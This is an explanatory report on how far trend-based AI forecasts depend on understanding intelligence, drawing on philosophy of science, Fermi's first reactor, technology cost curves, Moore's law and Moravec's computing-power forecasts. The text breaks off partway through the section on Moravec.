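# How much scientific understanding of intelligence AI forecasts based on trends need

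## What a trend forecast claims and what understanding could add

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from a graph. Researchers have measured some quantity for years, such as the computing power developers use to train a model or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The points lie close to a straight line, usually on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means growth by a constant percentage each year. The forecaster extends the line to find the year in which it will reach some important level. People have used this method to predict when machines will match humans at most intellectual work.

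Critics reply that nobody understands intelligence well enough to say what a point on such a line means or how long the line will stay straight. Some of them think AI is overrated, but others regard advanced AI as a mortal danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are in the second group, make this argument on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in answer to the question *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* Scott Alexander argues the other side in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that fully understanding a process gives the best forecast, but denies that ignorance entitles anyone to assume the trend is about to end.

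Trend extrapolation means predicting a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of change will continue. A causal model explains what produces a trend, so a forecaster can use it to work out how the trend would change if its causes changed. A black-box forecast uses only a series' past data, without a causal model. Few forecasts are purely black-box, because most forecasters know something about the causes and let that knowledge influence them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters set that threshold differently, so two forecasts with different dates may concern different events.

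In this report, a forecast is credible if people have good reason to act on the probabilities it states, which is a weaker standard than being right. If someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by a certain year and it doesn't arrive, that doesn't refute the forecast. A good reason to think the probability should have been 1 percent or 50 percent would discredit it. We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain. AGI will arrive at most once, so the credibility of an AGI forecast has to depend on its method and on how similar methods did on questions whose answers are now known.

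### Four things a forecaster may know

A filling bath illustrates the different kinds of knowledge that can go into a forecast. Someone measures the depth with a ruler every minute and gets 16, 18 and then 20 centimetres. These reliable measurements support the forecast that the water will be 30 centimetres deep in five more minutes.

The same person may also know that the tap delivers 12 litres a minute and that the bath has a floor area of 0.6 square metres, so the water must rise by 2 centimetres a minute. Knowing this doesn't change the forecast for the next five minutes, but it lets the forecaster handle a case that the readings do not cover. If someone opens the tap to 18 litres a minute, the water will rise by 3 centimetres a minute.

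The trend could also break. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate or shape of a trend because its causes have changed. Here the supply might fail, somebody might shut the tap, or the bath might have an overflow drain at 40 centimetres. If the drain can carry off 12 litres a minute, the water stops rising at 40 centimetres, and no readings taken below that height, however careful, would have revealed the drain.

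The remaining part is the target level, the value on the measured scale at which the forecaster expects the event to happen. If the bathtub's rim is at 50 centimetres and there is no drain, the bathroom floor will get wet 15 minutes from now. Someone who doesn't know the rim's height can predict the depth at any minute but not when the floor will get wet. The target level is often the difficult part of AI forecasts, because the trend is measured in FLOP or test scores and the question is about AGI.

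Partial knowledge of the target level is still useful, more so when the trend is steep. If a quantity grows tenfold every year, a forecaster who can place the target only within a factor of a thousand is left with three years of uncertainty about the date. If the quantity doubles every two years, the same factor leaves about twenty years of uncertainty. So showing that nobody knows the level is not enough to show that the forecast is useless, but a forecaster who relies on a steep trend needs to be sure that it will stay steep.

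The person by the bath did not need a theory of why water flows. A physicist who understood liquids well but overlooked the drain would do worse than a plumber who noticed it. This report uses these four kinds of knowledge (the series, the inputs, the break conditions and the target level) to compare the cases below. They are not an established classification. Each case ends with a note on which of them the forecaster had.

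### Building, predicting and explaining

Knowledge can help people build things, predict events or explain them, and the complaint that nobody understands intelligence conflates these aims. Building something requires knowing which steps produce it. Bakers leavened bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Predicting something requires knowing what will happen and when. Astronomers can predict and explain eclipses, but they cannot produce them. Explaining something requires knowing why it happens, and a historian may convincingly explain a war that nobody predicted.

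Explaining intelligence, building AI and forecasting its progress are different aims, so a gap in one proves little about the others. If developers can reach AGI using methods that work for reasons they do not understand, the lack of a theory of intelligence is no evidence that AGI is far away. Similarly, being able to build one kind of system does not make someone good at forecasting the next kind. Whether prediction can do without explanation altogether is a harder question, which philosophers of science debated for decades before anyone plotted AI benchmarks.

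### Whether prediction needs explanation

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, tied the two together as tightly as anyone has. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from two sorts of premises: statements of the conditions that held beforehand, and general laws. The laws must be necessary for the deduction, and the premises must be testable and true. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then shoots up, because the heat reaches the glass tube first and expands it, and only afterwards reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass. (Anyone who extrapolated from the first moments would have forecast a further fall.)

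They held that prediction has the same logical form as explanation. We call the argument an explanation if we look for the premises after the event, and a prediction if we derive the event from them before it happens. They called this difference merely "pragmatic". It follows that an explanation which could not have served as a prediction is incomplete. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed. On this view their explanation is incomplete, because nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone.

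The claim is that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. A critic of extrapolation would need the second part, because if it were true, a forecaster with no explanation would not have made a sound prediction.

The claim that every scientific prediction could also serve as an explanation does not hold up well. Philosopher Wesley Salmon's *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989) collects the standard counterexamples. A sharp drop in a barometer reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, because changes in the atmosphere cause both. Long before Newton, mariners knew how the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon. Their rule fits the 1948 scheme perfectly and gave good predictions, but they had no idea why the tides rise. Salmon also gives an example that involves no law, in which he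 tries many figs from one tree, finds them tasteless, and warns a friend not to eat the next one. He notes that Hempel later treated this half of the thesis as an open question.

The mariners' example offers some reassurance to a forecaster who has only a data series, but less than it first appears. Their rule had held under the same conditions twice a day for as long as anyone had sailed, but a growth trend passes each level only once. However smooth the trend has been so far, each new point is at a level where nobody has tested it before.

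Michael Scriven, another philosopher of science, disputed the first half of the thesis, the claim that explanations are potential predictions. He pointed out that evolutionary biology explains the species that have evolved but does not predict which ones will evolve next. His better-known example is paresis, a late form of syphilis that only people with untreated syphilis get. When a patient has paresis, the untreated infection explains it. But only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that he will not. Hempel answered that the infection alone does not adequately explain paresis, just as buying a ticket does not adequately explain winning a lottery. Salmon thinks the example is strong evidence against the broad version of the thesis, which includes statistical explanations. He thinks it does not count against the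 narrow version, where the event follows deductively from the premises and so could always have been deduced in advance.

Both of Scriven's examples weaken the case for requiring an understanding of intelligence before anyone forecasts it. A finished theory of intelligence might be like evolutionary biology, which explains a great deal but predicts almost nothing about when things will happen. The paresis case shows that a forecast can be good without any understanding of the disease. A doctor who knows only the counts can tell an untreated patient that the risk is about one in four, and the patient has good reason to act on that. But the doctor's forecast is based on many earlier patients, and a forecaster of AGI has no such set of past cases.

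Statisticians came to the matter from the practical end. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, complains that researchers in many fields assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. She defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal explanations, and predictive modelling as the use of a model or algorithm to predict new or future observations, which includes forecasting a series from its own past. The two aims favour different models, and the reason lies in how a prediction error breaks down. For a new observation the expected squared error is

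expected squared error = variance of the outcome + bias² + estimation variance

The variance of the outcome is random scatter, which remains even if the model is right and its parameters are exact. Bias comes from using the wrong model, and estimation variance comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries above all to remove bias, so that the model represents the theory faithfully. A researcher who wants to predict tries to reduce the total error, and may accept some bias to reduce estimation variance. Shmueli therefore concludes that a "wrong" model can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

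A made-up example shows the size of the effect. A quantity grows by 3 units a month on average, with random monthly scatter of standard deviation 10, and the forecaster has four months of data. The correct model allows for growth and estimates it as the mean of the four observed changes. Its expected squared error for next month's change is 100 from the scatter plus 100/4 from the estimate, or 125. A wrong model that assumes no growth has a lower expected squared error of 100 plus 3², or 109. With a hundred months of data, the correct model's error falls to 101, below the wrong model's 109. When forecasting the total change over a longer period, the scatter's contribution to the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of months ahead, while the contributions from bias and estimation grow with the square of that number, so a crude model that forecasts next month well can be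 far off ten years out.

Simple extrapolation is thus statistically defensible when data are few and noisy and the range is short, but only for forecasting the measured quantity. Shmueli argues that explaining and predicting differ because theories deal in constructs, abstractions such as anger or poverty, while data consist of measurements that represent those constructs imperfectly. Intelligence is a construct in this sense, and a benchmark score is a measurement. A forecaster can therefore predict the score accurately for years without knowing what it shows about intelligence.

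Her paper also recommends using predictive power to compare competing theories and to check how far a theory has got. This test applies to critics of trend forecasts too. A critic who claims to understand why AI progress must stall has a theory, and it ought to predict the next few data points better than extending the trend line does. If it repeatedly predicts them worse, that counts against the critic's claim to superior understanding, even if the trend line explains nothing.

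### Laws, trends and people who react

None of this settles how long a trend will last. Karl Popper addressed that problem in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the belief that history obeys laws that can be used to predict its course. He distinguished laws, which describe what happens whenever and wherever certain conditions hold, from statements about trends, which report that something rose or fell during a particular period. A statement about a trend can be true without guaranteeing that the trend will continue next year. Any explanation of a trend includes particular conditions, and the trend may end when those conditions no longer hold. Popper criticised historicists for being unable to imagine the circumstances in which their favourite trend would stop.

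The growth of training compute is a trend in this sense. It continues while companies keep finding the money, chips and electricity for larger training runs, and no law of nature guarantees that they will. A forecaster who has only the compute series is assuming that these conditions will persist, whether or not the forecast mentions them. That assumption may be sound, but whether it is depends on facts about budgets and power stations that are not in the series. A modest remedy, following Popper's argument, is to list the conditions and ask how each might fail before the target date. This requires a fair amount of knowledge about the industry and hardly any about the nature of intelligence.

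Popper also made a much bolder claim, quoted in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, that he had shown on strictly logical grounds that nobody can predict the future course of human history. He reasoned that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. AI progress depends on discoveries too, so his argument applies to forecasts that need one specific missing idea to turn up by a specific date. It doesn't seem to rule out forecasting AI progress in general. Predicting the content of a discovery more or less means making it, but predicting how often a field makes discoveries, or how fast they bring down a cost, doesn't require knowing what they are. Popper himself exempted conditional predictions, of the kind economists use to test their theories.

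In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described a way for trends to fail that can't happen with a bath, because it depends on people reacting. Economists at the time fitted large systems of equations to past data and used them to compare policies. In outline, the next state of the economy depends on its current state, policy, random shocks, and a set of fitted parameters. To try out a new policy, economists changed the policy variable and left the parameters alone. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise how people make decisions, and that people decide partly based on what they expect policy to be, so changing the policy also changes the parameters.

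His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. Lucas imagines sellers who see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, each seller takes part of the rise for higher demand for his own goods and produces more. In a simplified form of his equation,

output = normal output + a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

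where *a* is a positive number. Suppose people have long expected 2 percent inflation. Year by year, output is higher when inflation comes in above 2 and lower when it comes in below, and an economist who plots the data finds a stable trade-off. A government now decides to buy more output by holding inflation at 6 percent. It gets the extra output until sellers come to expect 6 percent. Then the bracket is zero, output is back to normal and the inflation remains. More volatile inflation also shrinks *a* itself, because sellers then put more of any price change down to the general level. The old data were accurate and the fit was good, and neither was any protection.

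Lucas praised the short-term record of the forecasting models and expected it to improve. But he noticed that practitioners achieved it by behaving as if the parameters drifted. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures back to 1929 were readily available. They re-estimated their equations often, and after a run of errors in one direction they shifted the forecast to compensate. Such methods work well a few quarters ahead. Over longer ranges, Lucas argued, ignoring the systematic causes of the drift leads to large and unpredictable errors. He also argued that if the parameters drift at random, forecast errors can be small next quarter even though uncertainty about the long run is unlimited.

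Lucas treated technology somewhat differently. In a footnote, he remarks that not all drift comes from changed expectations, and that a random walk, a path made of independent random steps, probably describes the effect of technological change on production well. A random walk's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a forecaster can keep extrapolating such a series as long as the stated range widens accordingly. But training compute depends partly on investment decisions, so Lucas's original argument applies to it with some force. Investors who believe a forecast of AGI may invest more and steepen the trend, and a government that believes the same forecast may restrict large training runs and flatten it. A forecaster with only the series can refit often and forecast only a short way ahead. Predicting the trend under a policy that no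 government has yet tried requires a model of how the people whose decisions drive it would respond.

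## Two forecasts from outside AI: the first nuclear reactor and the falling cost of technologies

Forecasting the first nuclear reactor did not involve the difficulty that Lucas found in economics, because forecasts do not change how neutrons behave. The forecasters also knew exactly what value their measured quantity had to reach, which is rare. Enrico Fermi's group built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, many holding lumps of uranium, and used measurements on the unfinished stack to predict the layer at which a chain reaction would sustain itself.

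### The pile and its threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, slightly more than two new neutrons. Some of these split further nuclei. The rest either escape through the surface of the pile or are absorbed by the graphite, the impurities or the uranium without splitting a nucleus. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. If k is 0.9, 1,000 neutrons produce 900 in the next generation, then 810, and the chain reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, they produce 1,100, then 1,210, and the number grows until something stops it. The threshold between dying out and growing, k = 1, therefore follows by arithmetic from the definition of k.

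Uranium also emits a few neutrons spontaneously, which makes it possible to watch the threshold approach from below. If S new neutrons start chains in each generation, the total number present settles at

S × (1 + k + k² + …) = S / (1 − k)

This is 10 times S when k is 0.9 and 100 times S when k is 0.99, and it has no finite value when k reaches 1. A bigger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k rises with every layer, provided that the material's k would be above 1 in an infinitely large pile.

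Every night the group left an indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the readings. A quantity that grows towards infinity is hard to extrapolate, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius, R², by the foil's activity, A. Smyth explains the reasoning in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official history. In material that would have a k of exactly 1 at unlimited size, A grows in proportion to R² and the ratio stays constant. In better material, A grows faster and the ratio falls to zero at the point where A becomes infinite, so the group only had to find where the falling curve would reach zero.

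| Layers built | Activity A (counts per minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 19 | 78 | 158 | 320 |
| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |
| 57 | divergent | 356 | – |

Fermi's curve reaches zero at about layer 56. The group stopped at layer 57, where k was about 1.0006 with all the neutron absorbers removed. Extrapolations from earlier layers were less accurate. A straight line through the readings at layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at layer 49, one through layers 36 and 47 at layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 at layer 56.

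Someone with only the activity readings would have made a much worse forecast. Activity grew steadily by about 11 percent a layer between layers 19 and 36. Extending that growth to layer 54 gives roughly 3,100 counts per minute, a quarter of what the group measured. Extending it to layer 57 gives about 4,300, but the activity there would have risen without limit. The early readings alone don't show at which layer this would happen. Fermi got the threshold from the theory, which he also used to choose which combination of measurements to plot.

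He wrote his report after the run, so it doesn't show what anyone predicted weeks earlier. But *Computations Forecast Success*, an account of the last days of construction, describes a forecast made on 1 December 1942. After the final layer went on, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the activity and were certain that the pile would sustain a chain reaction once someone withdrew the control rods. They locked the rods and waited for Fermi. The pile ran the next day at about half a watt.

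The group also had an estimate that did not depend on the growing pile. According to a first-person account at the Nuclear Museum, the physicists had already built and tested thirty smaller piles, each too small for a chain reaction. Experiments of this kind gave the value of k for each arrangement of uranium and graphite at unlimited size, which was 1.07 for uranium metal, and 1.04 and 1.03 for uranium oxide in two grades of graphite. These values turned out slightly too low. Smyth reports that the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. Those estimates included a generous margin, and the error was smaller in Fermi's own comparison. The small-pile results for the materials in the finished structure gave a critical radius of about 367 centimetres, while he observed 355, a difference explained by an error of 0.003 or 0.004 in k.

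They had also planned for an error in the other direction. They built the pile inside a tent of balloon cloth so that they could seal the tent and pump out the air if the pile fell short of the threshold. They also tested the graphite by brand and lot, because graphite that absorbed too many neutrons could have made a chain reaction impossible at any practical size.

### What Rutherford and Szilard could know in 1933

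Nobody could have made such a calculation nine years earlier. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, spoke about atomic energy to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes him as saying that anyone who thought of using it "with the means at present at our disposal" and with present knowledge was "talking moonshine". Two days later, *Splitting the Atom* (Ashburton Guardian, 1933) dropped the qualification and told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. But Rutherford was pessimistic about the future too. According to another record of the address, he added that people would probably never control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

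Rutherford had a good reason. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each hit released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that accelerating them all took far more energy than came out. Rutherford was right about that process, but he wrongly expected that no other would do better. In an earlier letter, which Badash and colleagues also quote, he reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it should have happened long ago on a planet as old as the Earth. This is close to a black-box forecast based on a very long record. But that record was a poor guide to what would happen once people purified uranium and graphite and stacked them in a lattice.

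Physicists had known for about thirty years that atoms held vast amounts of energy. The chemist Frederick Soddy had also recognised that they lacked a way to make the break-up of one radioactive atom set off the break-up of the next, as reactions do in a chemical explosive. After reading about Rutherford's speech while in London, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it would sustain a chain reaction. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the laws of such a reaction, including the idea of a critical mass.

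Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to test all 92 known elements, but couldn't interest other physicists in the idea. Other researchers discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei split. If no element had behaved as he needed, his reasoning would have been just as sound and nobody would have built a reactor. His reasoning was good grounds for a search, but he couldn't use it to predict when a reactor would be built.

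Even after the discovery of fission, experts disagreed about how seriously to take the possibility of a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that Fermi called it a "remote possibility" when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him about it. Pressed for a number, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that this was not remote. Fermi later led the group that built the first reactor. His estimate may have been reasonable before anyone had measured k, the neutron multiplication factor, but a government could not have used it to predict when a reactor would be built.

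By the autumn of 1942 Fermi had all four kinds of knowledge: a series of readings, measured inputs, a list of things that could spoil the result, and an exact target level. In 1934 Szilard knew the condition for a chain reaction but had no measurements to compare with it. AI forecasters are in nearly the opposite position from Szilard, with many series of measurements but no equivalent of k = 1 that their critics accept.

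### Falling costs

Knowing where a reactor goes critical does not help forecast the cost of its electricity. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare nuclear power with solar panels, which came into use at about the same time. The cost of nuclear electricity has varied a lot but has generally risen by a factor of two or three, while the price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The physics of nuclear power was well understood, but its costs depended on other things, and for several decades experts' forecasts of those costs in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

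A different approach is to ignore the causes and look at how costs have changed. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed rules for forecasting costs by hindcasting, which meant picking a past year, fitting each rule to the data before it, forecasting the later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Their final comparison used 37,745 forecast errors.

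The two best-known rules are

Moore's law: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright's law: cost = B × x^(−w)

where t is time in years, x is the total number of units produced so far, and B, a and w are constants fitted for each technology. Moore's law in this general form means that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, which people often explain as learning by doing. Wright's law forecast slightly better, but most of the rules performed about equally well. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and a little under 3 after twenty, going by the error trend that Nagy and colleagues fitted. One rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well and forecast so badly that they removed it from the comparison. Shmueli's warning about mistaking a good fit for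 predictive power applies here exactly.

The two laws forecast about equally well because cumulative production usually grew exponentially too. If it grows at a rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with w = a/g, so the two are hard to tell apart using past data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

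The two laws give different forecasts when yearly production stops growing. Suppose that cost has been falling at a rate of 0.10 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.30, so that w is one third. Factories then hold their yearly output constant for ten years. Under Moore's law, the cost still falls to 37 percent of its starting value. Under Wright's law, cumulative production only quadruples, so the cost falls to 63 percent. A forecaster who expects the old conditions to continue can use either law, but a government deciding whether to subsidise production has to know which is more accurate.

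### A formula for the error

A forecast is more useful with a stated margin of error, and Farmer and Lafond set out to provide one. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. (A forecaster in the past could not have known which these would be, so the selection probably flatters the results somewhat. Nuclear electricity was among the 13 they dropped.) Their simplest model is a random walk with drift:

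y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift μ is the average yearly change in y, which is negative when costs fall. The shock n(t) is that year's random departure from the drift, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage pushes the cost above the trend this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

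To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest value of y and add τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. This can go wrong in two ways. There will be τ new shocks, each with variance K², which together contribute K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only m noisy changes. Its variance is K²/m, and the mistake repeats every year, so it contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

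variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.15, their estimate for solar modules, and m = 30, the variance five years ahead is 0.0225 × (5 + 25/30), or about 0.13. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.36. Because y is a logarithm, one standard deviation means multiplying or dividing the cost by e^0.36, or about 1.4. Twenty years ahead, the variance is 0.75 and the factor is about 2.4. If the drift is −0.10 a year, the central forecast for twenty years ahead is a cost of about 14 percent of today's level, and under the model there is roughly a two-in-three chance that it will be between 6 and 32 percent.

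The formula assumes that the forecaster knows K. Estimating K from the same data increases the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With 30 yearly changes, this increase is only about 7%, but with five, the error doubles.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting with m = 5, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts, probably because of autocorrelation, where a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They therefore let each year's change include a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. In the worked example, this correction raises the factor from 1.4 to 1.6 at five years and from 2.4 to 3.2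 at twenty, but doesn't change the central forecast.

The correction is somewhat less secure than the rest, because θ was chosen to make the model match the errors. Estimates from the individual technologies average only about 0.25. The paper acknowledges that a single θ for every technology is probably wrong, and that its series are too short to tell whether the model is well specified. Still, adjusting this one number made the model match the errors at nearly twenty horizons, a test it could easily have failed.

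### Why this works without a mechanism, and where it stops

Like the doctor's one-in-four forecast for untreated syphilis, these error margins are based on a count of past cases, which here are earlier forecasts. Farmer and Lafond assume that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own drift and volatility, so errors in forecasting the price of polystyrene can be used to estimate errors in forecasting the price of solar panels. Some of the 53 technologies went through trend breaks, and the resulting errors are included in the total. The forecaster cannot predict when the next break will come, but the margins already allow for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the past.

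It doesn't allow for an unprecedented kind of break, and it applies only to the quantity in the data. What that quantity represents can also change. A television sold at the end of a series is much better than one sold at the start, so the fall in the cost of one television understates the progress.

Besides forecasting solar prices, the same paper mentions that a simple extrapolation of the growth in solar energy would give solar 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027. In late 2026, solar's share is far below that. The paper had not tested its method on production and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. Its tested margins for prices did not apply to how much solar power people would install.

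A cost forecast can give a date for an event if the event is a cost reaching a certain level. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar modules did in 2013 and whose price stays the same on average. If solar costs fall at a rate of 0.10 a year, the central forecast is that the two prices will meet after about 11 years. The target is a price, on the same scale as the trend, so forecasters don't need a theory to find it.

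### Moore's law and the industry that planned by it

Moore's law is the best-known of these trends and the one AI forecasters have used most. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), which reviews research on technological progress, Gordon Moore published in 1965 the original observation about the number of transistors on a chip, and Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, named it. In the popular version, the number doubles every two years.

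In Farmer and Lafond's data, which cover 38 years, the price of a transistor has a drift of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24. With these values, their model with autocorrelation gives an error factor of about 3 for a forecast ten years ahead. The trend lowers the price by a factor of about 150 over those ten years, so an error of a factor of 3 makes the forecast a little over two years early or late.

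People disagree about why the trend held for so long. One view is that the industry made it hold. A chip company, its equipment makers and its customers all have to invest years before a new generation of chips goes on sale, so they need a common schedule. Moore's law provided one, and from the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps listing what each generation would require. A company that fell behind the expected rate would lose to one that kept up. The other view puts more weight on physics. Shrinking a transistor makes it faster and cheaper and reduces its power use, so sales of each generation funded the next. Supporters of this view can also point out that exponential improvement is common. Nagy and colleagues found it, at slower rates, in products such as beer, where semiconductor roadmaps are unlikely to explain it.

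If planning kept the trend steady, the transistor series should be unusually smooth, and to some extent it is. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to fluctuate more. Their fitted line implies a K of about 0.40 for a technology improving as fast as the transistor, well above the actual 0.24. But memory chips, which come from the same industry, have a K of 0.38, about what the line implies. Hard disks are smoother than the line implies, although their progress depends on different physics. Three series are too few to decide between the explanations, and both could be partly right. Physics may have made the improvements possible, while planning set the pace at which companies adopted them.

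The dispute makes little difference to a forecast a few years ahead while companies keep investing as before, but it matters a great deal for predicting the end of the trend. If physics sets the pace, forecasters should watch how close transistors are to the size of atoms. If shared expectations set it, they should watch the cost of a new factory and whether companies still believe their rivals will build one. In that case, Lucas's argument about changing expectations also applies.

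A forecaster who extends Moore's law therefore has a long series and a tested margin of error. Wright's law adds cumulative production as a possible input, and people disagree about what would break the trend. The series provides target levels only for the price or number of transistors, so people who used it to predict when machines would equal the human brain had to find the level required for that elsewhere.

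## Moravec, Kurzweil and the objection that cognition must be understood first

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then used a chart of computing costs to forecast when such a computer would exist. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) concluded that machines would match human intelligence within forty years, or by about 2028. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil later made similar forecasts famous. Critics of both men objected that faster computers will not produce intelligence until scientists understand how thinking works.

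### From the retina to the whole brain

Nobody understood the whole brain well enough to count its operations, so Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists knew its circuits well, and robotics researchers had written programs that did similar work. The calculation appears with all its numbers in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals edges and movements in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

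1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

Moravec then scaled the retina figure up to the whole brain. In 1988 he multiplied it by 10,000 and got 10^13, or ten trillion, operations a second. In 1998 he multiplied by 100,000 and got 10^14. Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he first scaled by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper gives the brain only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling strictly by neuron count would have given 10^12. Although the retina figure is based on real programs and anatomy, the estimate for the whole brain therefore varies by a factor of a hundred depending on how that figure is scaled.

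Moravec checked the larger figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. The two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody had measured it. A tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the check rules out very little.

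It also matters which human ability the machine has to match. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at seeing and moving. He based his target on seeing and moving, the abilities that evolution had refined longest. That makes sense for a robot that can do everything a person can, but a machine could do much human work before it reached that target.

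### The hardware arrived roughly on time

Moravec based his forecast on the falling cost of computing, a trend related to Moore's law but going back to mechanical calculators. In 1991 he put the improvement at a factor of a thousand every twenty years, or doubling about every two years. He predicted in *Mind Children* that, at this rate, $10 million supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030.

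The supercomputer forecast was good. Yudkowsky dates the crossing to 2008, but by Moravec's account several supercomputers had passed ten trillion operations a second by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech got there with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers, for about $6 million. The 1998 forecast, that cheap machines would reach 10^14 in the 2020s, has also held up fairly well. By 2025 a $2,000 graphics card could do roughly 10^14 simple arithmetic operations a second. (It had about 32 gigabytes of memory, though, and Moravec thought that matching a brain would take 100 terabytes.)

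Moravec gave reasons for expecting the trend to continue. In the mid-1970s, engineers published many articles arguing that chips were close to their limits, because their details were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them and the wires would soon interfere with each other. The industry solved these problems, often with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years. In 1998 Moravec went through the new worries, including heat and the billion-dollar cost of a factory, and explained why he expected the industry to overcome them as well.

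### When did Moravec expect AI?

Yudkowsky uses Moravec as an example of failed forecasting. In a 2021 dialogue, he has an imaginary Moravec of 1988 predict strong AI (roughly what people now call AGI) in about 2010, when a supercomputer would match the brain. If Moravec did make that forecast, it failed completely.

Moravec himself did not give that date, however. In *Mind Children* he predicted human equivalence in forty years, and in 1991 he expected robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. He thought there would be a gap between the first adequate supercomputer and the first humanlike machine because, as the 1998 paper explains, nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were already available. Such a machine would pay for itself only when its "brain" cost about $1,000. He also believed that a lack of computing power had held AI back.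 From 1960 to 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, while the typical AI program still ran on a machine that did about a million instructions a second.

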